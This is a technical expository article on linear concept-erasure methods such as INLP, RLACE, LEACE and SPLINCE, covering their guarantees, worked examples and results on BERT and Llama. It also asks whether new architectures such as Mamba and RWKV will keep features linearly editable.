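# Linear concept erasure and whether future AI architectures will keep features linearly editable

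## Concepts, representations and the question about new architectures

Concept erasure removes information about one chosen property from a neural network's internal vectors. The property, called the concept and written Z, might be the gender of the person a text describes, or whether a word is a noun or a verb. The best understood methods apply the same linear edit to every vector, and the most recent come with a proof that no linear classifier can recover Z afterwards. Most of the evidence on how well this works inside a language model comes from transformers, the design behind most current systems. Other designs now compete with transformers, and nobody yet knows whether they will store concepts in a form that linear edits can erase.

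### Layers, representations and memory

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. A language model first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. Each layer then computes new vectors from the old ones. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a representation. Papers also call it an activation or hidden state, or an embedding when it stands for a single word. A representation typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry may not mean anything by itself.

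In a transformer, a layer adds to the representation instead of replacing it. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, write the update as

$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$,

where $h_l$ is the representation that enters layer $l$ and $F_l$ is whatever that layer computes. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. What an early layer writes there stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it, which makes the stream an obvious place to edit.

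A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network passes a fixed-size memory, called the recurrent state, from each token to the next. Paulo and colleagues count as recurrent any model that generates text with constant memory and in linear time, and they study two families, Mamba and RWKV. The state is a vector in RWKV version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5. These models also have a residual stream, so they hold information in two places, and editing the stream at one token does not change what the state has already stored from earlier tokens.

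### Linear probes and projections

To find out whether representations encode a concept, researchers train a classifier on the representations of labelled examples. A linear probe is the simplest such classifier. It computes a score $w \cdot x + c$, a weighted sum of the entries of the representation $x$ plus a constant, and predicts the label from that score. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the score depends only on how far $x$ extends along it.

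A feature is linearly accessible if a linear probe can read its value from the model's hidden state. The linear representation hypothesis is a stronger claim about how the whole hidden state is built. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes it by treating the hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept. In a common variant, the feature's value scales its vector. A probe can succeed even where the hypothesis fails, since a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries may predict gender even if the hidden state is not a sum of concept vectors.

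Erasure uses projection. A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. For a single direction $b$ of length 1, the projection of a vector $v$ onto the line is $(v \cdot b)\,b$, the part of $v$ that lies along $b$. Subtracting it leaves a vector with no component in that direction. For example, if $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (2, 1)$, then $v \cdot b = 2$, the projection is $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the remainder is $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $b$ is zero. A probe with its weights along $b$ now gives every vector the same score, so it is useless, but a probe with weights in a different direction may still work. Much of the past research on linear erasure has therefore searched for directions whose removal makes all linear probes fail at once.

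### Why researchers erase concepts

One motive for concept erasure is fairness. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, give hiring and loan approval as examples of decisions that should not depend on race, gender or age. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, describe a hypothetical search engine that uses word vectors in which computing terms are closer to male names than to female names. If two students' web pages differ only in the names John and Mary, the search engine ranks John's page higher for a query about computer science students.

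Deleting gendered words from the text does not solve this. Ravfogel and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They measured how closely the classifier's gender gap in each profession tracked the share of women in that profession. Earlier researchers had removed names and pronouns and still found a correlation of 0.71. Erasing gender from the vectors, with names and pronouns left in the text, brought the correlation to 0.425.

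The other motive is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test for use by erasing the concept and measuring how the output changes, which Elazar and colleagues named amnesic probing in 2021. If a language model gets much worse at predicting words after part of speech is erased, it presumably relied on part of speech. This inference depends on the edit's surgicality, meaning how well it preserves everything else. An edit that also damages unrelated information makes the network look more dependent on the concept than it is.

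Erasing a concept is not quite the same as achieving either goal. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) erased gender from BERT, a transformer that they had trained further on the profession task. Linear classifiers' accuracy at recovering gender fell from about 97% to 55%, close to the 53.5% they would get by always guessing the majority gender. But the gap between men and women in how often the system recognized their true profession only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. The researchers concluded that the link between the predictability of gender and this fairness measure "is not clear cut".

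### From a gender direction to LEACE

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings trained on Google News, in which analogous word pairs have similar vector differences. Man minus woman is close to king minus queen, and also to computer programmer minus homemaker. They computed the difference vectors for ten pairs, such as she/he and daughter/son, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among them. For words that should be gender-neutral, such as occupations, they subtracted the projection onto this direction and rescaled the result to length 1. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this removed the bias only superficially, because classifiers could still predict a word's original gender association from the rest of the vector.

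People are poor at guessing which directions a network uses to encode gender, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, learns them from data. It trains a linear classifier to predict Z, projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace (the subspace in which its weights have no effect), and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier does better than a rule that uses only the proportions of the labels. This condition is called linear guardedness, and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) later defined it formally. On word vectors, removing ten learned directions cut the accuracy of gender prediction to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones left it at 80.7%. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. The drawback is that INLP can remove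 many directions. For BERT's vectors it used 300 classifiers, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

RLACE, the 2022 method of Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, treats erasure as a game. One player picks a projection that removes a fixed number of directions, and the other picks the best linear predictor of Z from what remains. The method looks for the projection that makes this predictor least accurate. On the vectors of a BERT model without further training, removing one direction lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.3% to 52.5% and that of profession prediction by 0.3 points. INLP needed about 100 directions for the same effect on gender and lowered profession accuracy by seven points. Ravfogel and colleagues explain the difference using the simpler case of linear regression, where the direction that best predicts Z is generally not the one to remove. Because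 the entries of a representation are correlated, some of the covariance with Z survives after INLP deletes the best predictor, and the next classifier can use it. Removing the direction of the covariance itself leaves a linear regressor unable to predict Z. They also tested the older strategy of training the network against an adversary that tries to predict gender. The adversaries ended up near chance, but newly trained classifiers recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

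Spectral attribute removal (SAL), introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), also starts from covariance. It computes the matrix of covariances between the entries of the representation and the labels, uses a standard decomposition to find the directions that co-vary most with Z, and projects those out, without training a classifier. On word vectors, SAL took 0.03 seconds against 50 for INLP, and removing two directions brought a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.2%. SAL also needed fewer labels. In a sentiment task where only 5,000 examples were labelled with the writer's ethnic group, SAL kept sentiment accuracy at 76% on balanced data, while INLP reduced it to 57%. A related method needs only one projection, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that it removes the concept about as well as many rounds of INLP while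 changing the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) followed these increasingly efficient methods with a theorem. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is a formula for the edit that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change to the representations. The theorem also implies that SAL and the single-projection method reach linear guardedness under suitable settings, which explains some of the earlier successes. Because the edit is so small, LEACE can be applied at every layer of a transformer in order, a procedure called concept scrubbing. INLP does so much collateral damage that applying it at several layers reduces the output to gibberish. More recently, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) recovers the RLACE objective as a special case of a broader framework.

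### Will linear erasure still matter?

Applying a theorem about vectors to neural networks requires an extra premise, and *LEACE* supplies an empirical one. Interpretability research has found that networks "can be usefully described as encoding features in linear subspaces", so erasure in deep networks may not need nonlinear methods. This finding concerns networks that existed by 2023, and it may not hold for future ones. Paulo and colleagues open their study of recurrent models by noting that Mamba and RWKV had matched or beaten transformers of equal size at language modelling, which suggested to them that future systems may be built on "completely new architectures". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the great majority of interpretability research has covered only three families of models, and that studying transformers alone cannot show which findings are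 specific to them and which hold generally.

People can doubt that the LEACE theorem will hold for a new architecture, or that it will have any bearing on what the new network does. These two worries are different but easy to confuse.

There is no reason to doubt that the theorem will hold. It concerns a random vector X and a label Z, and it asks for little more than that the entries of X have finite variance and that every class occurs. The origin of X makes no difference. One could flatten Mamba's recurrent state into a vector, fit the edit, and be sure that no linear classifier can predict Z from the result on data of the same distribution. The vectors need not come from a network at all. The RLACE experiments included raw photographs of faces, 2,500 pixels each, and removing one direction was enough to stop linear classifiers from telling who wore glasses. (The edit did this partly by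 giving everybody a kind of smudged sunglasses.)

Whether the guarantee matters depends on what processes the vector next. In the biography classifiers, a large frozen network produces a vector, and a single linear layer turns it into scores for the professions. That layer can do only what a linear probe could do with the vector, so linear guardedness covers it, whatever architecture produced the vector. The situation is different if the edit is in the middle of a deep network, with twenty nonlinear layers still to come. *LEACE* states that if no classifier in some class can predict Z, the network cannot use Z either, provided that the class is expressive enough relative to the network, but linear classifiers are far less expressive than twenty nonlinear layers.

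As an artificial example, suppose a network stores gender in the length of a vector, long for one gender and short for the other, with each gender's vectors spread evenly over all directions. No linear probe does better than chance, so the vectors are already linearly guarded and LEACE correctly leaves them unchanged. The next layers can still recover gender perfectly by squaring the entries and adding them up, so the theorem holds for this network but is useless for controlling it.

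The usefulness of linear erasure inside a network therefore depends on whether the parts of the network that use a concept mostly use its linear trace. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, judges the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. In support of this weaker form, it cites the success of linear probes, of steering (adding a vector to the activations to change behaviour) and of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split representations into candidate features. This evidence comes from existing models, and how far it applies to new architectures depends on why networks store features linearly. Jiang and colleagues (2024) attribute linearity to training, specifically to next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent, while *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes it to the architecture,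 arguing that linear directions are necessary in models whose parts communicate through linear interfaces.

These accounts lead to different forecasts. If training causes features to be linear, a new design that still learns by predicting the next token should remain linearly editable. If the interface is the cause, that design could lose linearity as soon as its builders replace the residual stream with something nonlinear. Linearity could also be lost without a new architecture. *LEACE* suggests applying concept scrubbing during training, but leaves open whether gradient descent would then produce completely nonlinear encodings of the erased concept, which would bypass the constraint.

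## The guarantee of linear erasure

The definition of linear guardedness determines how a network can get around it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* defines guardedness relative to a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, that use the representation X to assign a probability to each possible value of Z. A classifier's cross-entropy is its average penalty for assigning too little probability to the true value. The information about Z that the family can extract from X is the lowest cross-entropy that a constant guess can reach minus the lowest that the family can reach. X guards Z against the family if this difference is below a small tolerance ε.

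*LEACE* drops the tolerance and allows other penalties. A predictor gives each of k classes a score, and a loss function L(η, z) penalizes the scores η when the true class is z. X guards Z if no other random vector would give the best predictor in the family a higher expected loss. Equivalently, no predictor in the family has a lower expected loss on X than the best constant predictor. A vector that is always zero makes every predictor constant, so the highest loss a vector can force on the best predictor is at least the loss of the best constant. It can't be higher, because the family includes the constant predictors, and their loss doesn't depend on the vector.

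Linear guardedness is the case where the predictors have the form η(x) = b + Ax and the losses are all the nonnegative functions that are convex in the scores. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the error rate (the share of wrong guesses) is not.

Write Z as a vector with a 1 in the place of the true class and 0 elsewhere. *LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

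- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant.
- Every class has the same mean representation, so $E[X \mid Z=j] = E[X]$ for all j.
- Every entry of X has zero covariance with every entry of Z.
- Every linear predictor gives the same average score in every class, a property known as statistical parity.

The condition on losses covers infinitely many predictors and loss functions, but checking the condition on means only requires averaging the vectors in each class and comparing the averages.

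### Why equal means are necessary and sufficient

Suppose that every class has the same mean μ, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Within class j, this gives

$E[L(\eta(X), j) \mid Z=j] \;\ge\; L(E[\eta(X) \mid Z=j],\, j) \;=\; L(b + A\mu,\, j)$.

The equality on the right holds because η is linear, so the average of the scores is the score of the average. Averaging over the classes gives

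$E[L(\eta(X), Z)] \;\ge\; E[L(b + A\mu,\, Z)]$.

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor that outputs b + Aμ for every input. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well, which means X linearly guards Z.

For the converse, cross-entropy alone is enough. The best constant gives class j its true frequency $p_j$. If no linear predictor beats this constant, then moving the weights A slightly away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss there must be zero. For the weights that produce the score of class j, the derivative is

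$E[(p_j - Z_j)\,X] \;=\; p_j\,(E[X] - E[X \mid Z=j])$.

Since $p_j$ is positive, the derivative is zero only if the mean of class j equals the overall mean. The derivative is also the negative of the covariance of X with $Z_j$, which proves the condition on covariances. If the means differ, a probe that starts from the constant guess can lower its loss by moving its weights along the covariance.

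Statistical parity follows because the average score in class j is b plus A times the mean of that class, and the class means are equal. But this is parity of average scores, and decisions usually depend on whether a score exceeds a threshold. In an artificial example, X is a single number and two classes are equally likely. In class A, X is −1 two times out of three and 2 otherwise. In class B, it is 1 two times out of three and −2 otherwise. Both means are zero, so X linearly guards Z, and logistic regression (the standard linear classifier, which minimizes cross-entropy) learns a weight of zero. Yet the rule "guess A if X is negative, otherwise B" is right two times out of three.

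The claim that no linear classifier beats a constant guess holds for convex losses, and therefore for probes trained in the usual way, but it does not strictly hold for accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness* gives a separate definition for accuracy and uses it to prove that any linear classifier's yes/no decisions are nearly independent of Z if the two classes are equally common and no linear classifier's accuracy exceeds that of a constant guess by ε or more. The difference between the classes in the rate of "yes" plus the difference in the rate of "no" is then at most 4ε.

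### Deriving the smallest edit

Most representations are not guarded to begin with, and the task is to edit them until they are. Consider an affine edit, r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the cross-covariance matrix, with one column per class that holds the covariances of that class's label with the entries of X. Adding a constant does not change covariances, and multiplying by P multiplies them by P, so

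$\mathrm{Cov}(PX + b,\, Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$.

The edit guards Z exactly when P sends every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. The entries of Z always add up to one, so these columns add up to zero, and for k classes the edit has to remove at most k − 1 directions. For two classes, it only has to remove the direction of the difference between the class means.

Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, which would erase everything. LEACE chooses the one that minimizes the mean squared distance between the edited and original vectors. The result is

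$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - E[X])$, with $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$.

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of X, the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse where one exists), and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. Multiplying by W whitens the centred vector, so that its entries have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Π then picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with Z. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x, which leaves the mean of X unchanged.

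For example, take two equally likely classes with means (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and let the covariance matrix of all the data together be

$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$.

The classes differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, so the edit must remove the direction (1, 0). The simplest way is to set the first coordinate to zero with the orthogonal projection, which maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$. The mean squared distance it moves a point is the variance of $x_1$, which is 2.

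LEACE does better. Whitening moves the class means to about ±(0.79, −0.21), and projecting out this direction and then unwhitening gives

$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$,

so $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(x_2/2,\, x_2)$. The second coordinate does not change, and the cost is the average of $(x_1 - x_2/2)^2$, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Both class means end up at the origin, as the guarantee requires.

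LEACE changes X less than orthogonal projection does because the coordinates are correlated. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so the edit can keep it and use it to predict the first. The best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $x_2/2$, and LEACE replaces $x_1$ with this prediction, while orthogonal projection replaces it with zero. In general, LEACE replaces each entry of X with its best linear prediction from the combinations of entries that have no covariance with Z. Each entry is a separate prediction problem, so the same solution is optimal however the squared distance is weighted.

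A projection of this kind is oblique, meaning it moves points onto the remaining subspace at a slant. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. But guardedness only determines which directions P must remove, not the subspace onto which it maps the data. An orthogonal projection always makes that subspace perpendicular to the removed directions, regardless of how the data is distributed.

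The example also shows why INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction, tends to remove too much. The least-squares probe for these two classes has weights along (2, −1), not (1, 0), because it uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. Removing (2, −1) leaves the class means at ±(0.2, 0.4), so a new probe can still predict the class. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which erases both coordinates entirely.

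Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique projections can lengthen vectors. LEACE, for example, maps (0, 2) to (1, 2). When *LEACE* first applied the method at every layer of a language model in turn, the vectors grew without bound at certain layers of some models, and the outputs became invalid. The paper solved this by mixing LEACE's matrix with the orthogonal projection until the total variance was no larger than before. The mixture still guards the concept because both matrices send the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero.

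LEACE also works for a continuous concept such as age, but only when the loss is squared error. Zero covariance then means the best linear regression of Z on X has zero slope.

### The 2023 results on BERT

*LEACE* tested the formula on the biographies from the earlier INLP and RLACE experiments, using last-layer vectors from a BERT model without fine-tuning. Removing one direction with LEACE reduced gender prediction accuracy to chance. RLACE nearly matched this result with a similarly small edit but took around a hundred times as long, while INLP was much less effective.

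The profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it classified their profession correctly (the true-positive-rate gap, as a root mean square over professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

However, refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158, so most of the improvement in fairness disappeared, even though the vectors were equally guarded in both cases. This probably happened because the gap compares men and women within each profession, while LEACE equalizes the means of all men and all women in the data. Male and female surgeons, for example, can still have different mean vectors, which a refitted classifier can exploit.

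The difference in the number of directions removed is clearer for part of speech. With 18 tags, the theorem allows an edit that removes 17 directions, and LEACE removed 17 from BERT's vectors. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Steering as a special case

Steering usually edits activations along the direction from the mean activation without a concept to the mean with it. A common way to suppress the concept is to scale this direction to length 1 and subtract the activation's projection onto it. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this method is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, so that whitening changes nothing.

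Raw activations generally do not meet that requirement, but the recipe still removes the difference between the class means, so it achieves linear guardedness with a somewhat larger edit than necessary. In the two-class example it gives $(0, x_2)$ at a cost of 2, the same as the orthogonal projection. People who steer models this way have therefore been doing linear erasure.

Gaintseva and colleagues also derive an edit that replaces a concept with its opposite. It subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts, which reverses the sign of the representation's covariance with Z instead of setting it to zero. All these edits are affine, so developers can often multiply them into a neighbouring weight matrix, and the edited model then runs as fast as the original.

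### Oracle LEACE

LEACE needs labels to fit P and b, but afterwards it edits new vectors without knowing their labels. If the label of every example is available, a smaller edit is possible. Oracle LEACE predicts X from Z by least squares and keeps what the prediction misses:

$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z - E[Z])$.

For two equally likely classes, this moves every vector by half the difference between the class means, in opposite directions for the two classes. In the example, it subtracts (1, 0) from the vectors of one class and adds (1, 0) to those of the other. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 1.5 for LEACE, and the variation within each class does not change.

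EleutherAI, a research organization that helped to develop LEACE, warns that this edit can increase the amount of nonlinear information about the concept. Because the edit depends on Z, it can leave traces of Z in the vectors. For example, suppose X is either 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.25 in one class and 0.75 in the other. Before the edit, even the best possible classifier is right only 75% of the time. Oracle LEACE adds 0.25 to X in the first class and subtracts 0.25 in the second. The first class now contains only the values 0.25 and 1.25, and the second only −0.25 and 0.75. Both means are 0.5, so linear regression can't use X to predict the class, but a nonlinear classifier can be right every time because the classes share no values.

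In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI trained deep networks from scratch on data edited with Oracle LEACE, and the networks often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI recommends Oracle LEACE mainly for frozen models, which cannot learn to use the traces of the concept that the editing adds. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the concept Z, because its output depends only on X, and no function of X can contain more information about Z than X does.

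### Preserving information about a task

A small mean squared change is not always a harmless one. LEACE treats all variation in X alike, including variation that matters for the model's task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the smallest edit that satisfies both

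$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ and $P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$,

where Y is a label for the task, such as profession. The edit removes all covariance with Z and leaves the covariance with Y exactly as it was. In the two-class example, suppose the covariance with Y points along (1, 1). LEACE would turn this direction into (0.5, 1). SPLINCE maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, which leaves (1, 1) alone but raises the cost from 1.5 to 2. If Y's covariance pointed along (1, 0), the two constraints would contradict each other and no such edit would exist.

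SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL (the orthogonal projection that removes the directions of covariance) all remove the same directions. Holstege and colleagues prove that, as a result, a new linear classifier trained on the edited vectors without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions whichever edit was used. In the example, every linear function of $(0, x_2)$, $(x_2/2, x_2)$ or $(x_2, x_2)$ is a multiple of $x_2$, and the classifier's weights can produce any multiple in all three cases.

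The choice of edit matters if the next layer stays fixed, as it does when researchers edit a trained network. Holstege and colleagues tested this at the last layer of several of Meta's open Llama language models. They wanted to stop the models from inferring gender from stereotypes, such as that plumbers are men, while keeping factual cues, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, where a factor of 1 would mean no influence. This factor fell to 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. The factor for factual cues was 15.71 before editing, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, the factor for factual cues fell from 19.02 to 7.68 after LEACE and to 13.43 after SPLINCE.

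SPLINCE therefore keeps more of the factual signal than LEACE, but preserving a covariance does not ensure that the next layer uses the signal in the same way. In Llama 2 7B, the signal became much stronger than it had been. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network, where it can distort the vectors too much.

They also found an advantage for SPLINCE with retrained classifiers when the classifiers were regularized and the task was strongly correlated with the concept. A 2026 comparison in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* found almost no advantage in worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of task label and concept. After erasure, SPLINCE and LEACE had identical scores on three datasets and differed by half a point on the fourth.

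The same comparison shows how much damage a minimal edit can do. In one of the datasets, Waterbirds, pictures of land birds and water birds have backgrounds that correlate with the type of bird. Erasing the background with LEACE reduced worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7%. When the researchers trained a transformation to separate the two concepts before applying LEACE, it was 74.5%. The damage therefore came from the way the original vectors mixed background and bird, and no other edit that removed the same directions could have fixed that.

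### What the guarantee assumes

The origin of X makes no difference to the theorem, but the labels, the data and the classifier that tries to recover Z do.

The labels have to be right, although some errors are harmless. If a concept has two values and annotators flip labels at random, without regard to X, the covariance between X and the labels shrinks but keeps its direction, so LEACE still removes the correct direction. Systematic errors are worse. If a part-of-speech tagger consistently mistakes a certain kind of noun for a verb, the class means change, and LEACE equalizes the wrong ones. This matters in practice because *LEACE* used an automatic tagger to label the text for its experiments on language models.

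The formula also needs accurate means and covariances, which in practice are estimated from a sample. LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal on the examples used for fitting, but small differences remain on new examples, and a probe with enough data can detect them. The error in an estimated mean shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so rare classes are the most likely to leak. For language models, *LEACE* used about four million tokens to fit the edit. The method can update the statistics as data comes in, without storing all the vectors. *Log-linear Guardedness* leaves open how closely guardedness on a sample carries over to the population. In its tests with RLACE, linear classifiers did at most 2% better than always guessing the majority class.

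The guarantee no longer holds if the data changes. Suppose the class means from the example are (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5) in a new collection of texts. The old edit turns them into (−0.25, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.5), so a linear probe can tell the classes apart again. Editing a network can cause such a change in the data, because an edit at one layer alters the vectors that reach all later layers. Concept scrubbing therefore fits LEACE one layer at a time, on vectors that already reflect the earlier edits.

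Finally, whatever reads the vectors has to be linear, and even a linear classifier can fail this condition. Suppose again that a frozen network is followed by a single linear layer that scores professions. Linear guardedness ensures that each profession's average score is the same for men and women, but the system then picks the profession with the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. *Log-linear Guardedness* gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. If opposite quadrants belong to the same gender, the two genders can have the same mean, and the data is then linearly guarded. A linear layer with four outputs can still identify the quadrant by its highest score, and the quadrant reveals the gender.

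The same thing can happen with real vectors. After RLACE had erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies, the researchers trained classifiers with several outputs specifically to leak it. Four to eight outputs were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. An ordinary profession classifier, which isn't trained to leak gender, need not leak as much. The paper proves under some simplifying assumptions that the decision of a classifier with only two outputs cannot leak more than the tolerance ε. In the corresponding experiments, classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked far less information about gender than the original vectors contained.

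## What it means for a feature to be hard to edit linearly

Linear guardedness can change what a network does, depending on how the network encodes a concept in its vectors and how later layers read it. Calling a feature "linear" leaves this unclear, because the word can mean that the network encodes the feature linearly, that a linear probe can read it, or that a linear edit can remove it.

### Writing, reading and removing a feature

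Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define writing and reading separately. A feature is any function that assigns a number to a text, such as 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 otherwise. Let $f(\ell)$ be the model's representation of a text ℓ, with d entries, and let $z_1, \dots, z_m$ be the values of m features. Linear representation means that each feature has a fixed representation vector $a_i$ and that, for every text,

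$f(\ell) = \sum_i z_i(\ell)\,a_i$.

Linear accessibility means that feature i has a probe vector $b_i$ with

$|\,b_i \cdot f(\ell) - z_i(\ell)\,| < \varepsilon$

for every text in a chosen set, where ε is the error one is willing to tolerate.

Putting the first formula into the second shows what the probe measures:

$b_i \cdot f(\ell) = \sum_j z_j(\ell)\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$.

The probe works if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and the other products, which Garg and colleagues call interference, are close to zero. The representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular. For example, if "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly because its product with the "happy" vector is zero. The probe (0, 1) reads "happy". Garg and colleagues prove that probes can work even when all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and each is almost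 perpendicular to its own probe vector. This requires long vectors, though. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the errors are small, each feature's representation and probe vectors nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular.

Neither definition mentions editing. Call a feature linearly editable if some affine edit removes its contribution and leaves the contributions of the other features alone. A feature that is both linearly represented and linearly accessible has this property. Read its value with the probe and subtract that amount of its representation vector:

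$f - (b_i \cdot f)\,a_i = \sum_{j \neq i} z_j a_j + (z_i - b_i \cdot f)\,a_i$.

The last bracket is smaller than ε, so the result is almost exactly the vector the model would have produced for a text without feature i. For example, a text with two units of "cat" and one of "happy" has the representation (3, 1). The probe outputs 2, and subtracting (2, 0) leaves (1, 1), the vector for "happy" alone.

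If the feature is linearly represented but not linearly accessible, a similar edit still removes it. When $b_i$ is scaled so that $b_i \cdot a_i = 1$, $z_i$ cancels from the formula, and if $z_i$ is independent of the other features, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover it. But the interference does not cancel, and it leaves a random amount of $a_i$ in the vector, which may affect later layers as a real signal would.

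Erasure works less well when a probe can read a feature but the representation is not a sum of feature vectors. Subtracting what the probe reads removes one trace of the feature but may leave others that are not multiples of any fixed vector.

Correlations between features complicate even the favourable case. The covariance of the representation with feature i is $\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(z_j, z_i)\,a_j$. If the features are uncorrelated, this is a multiple of $a_i$, and LEACE removes exactly the right direction. If gender is correlated with profession, the sum also contains profession vectors, so LEACE removes a mixture of gender and profession directions. Deleting only the gender feature would not achieve linear guardedness, because a probe could still predict gender from profession.

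*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes three older definitions, proposed by Park and colleagues in 2024, that are more closely related to editing. The first requires that the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen" lie in a shared subspace. The second requires that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third that adding a steering vector changes it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product unifies the three definitions, but their proof covers only the model's last layer. Steering is also easier than erasure, because it can push every representation the same way, whereas erasure has to subtract an amount that depends on the feature's current value.

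### How many dimensions linear reading costs

Models probably need to store many more features than they have dimensions. This is possible if only a few features are active in any one text. Garg and colleagues ask how large the number of dimensions d has to be if at most k of the m features are nonzero.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, a classical result from compressed sensing gives the answer. About

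$d = O(k \log(m/k))$

dimensions are enough, where O means "at most a constant times". The decoder considers all lists of feature values that would produce the observed vector and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. It recovers the true values exactly, but the calculation is an optimization problem, not a weighted sum.

For linear decoders, Garg and colleagues prove that

$d = O_\varepsilon(k^2 \log m)$

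dimensions are enough and that at least

$d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\dfrac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\dfrac{m}{k}\right)$

are necessary. Here Ω means "at least a constant times", and the subscript shows that the constant depends on the error ε.

The square comes from interference. In the worst case, all k active features push a probe's reading in the same direction, so the error from each must be at most about ε/k. Random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have dot products of around $1/\sqrt{d}$. Keeping these dot products below ε/k takes at least about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, and the factor log m is enough to keep all pairs of features within that limit at once.

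The lower bound is harder to prove, because a cleverer choice of vectors might do better than a random one. The products $b_i \cdot a_j$ form an m-by-m matrix whose rank cannot exceed d. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank, so if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A counting argument then shows that some probe suffers interference from 2k features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, which is enough to exceed the permitted error.

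With m = 100 million features, natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

| Active features k | Nonlinear decoding | Linear decoding, lower bound | Linear decoding, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 700 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 30,000 | 180,000 |

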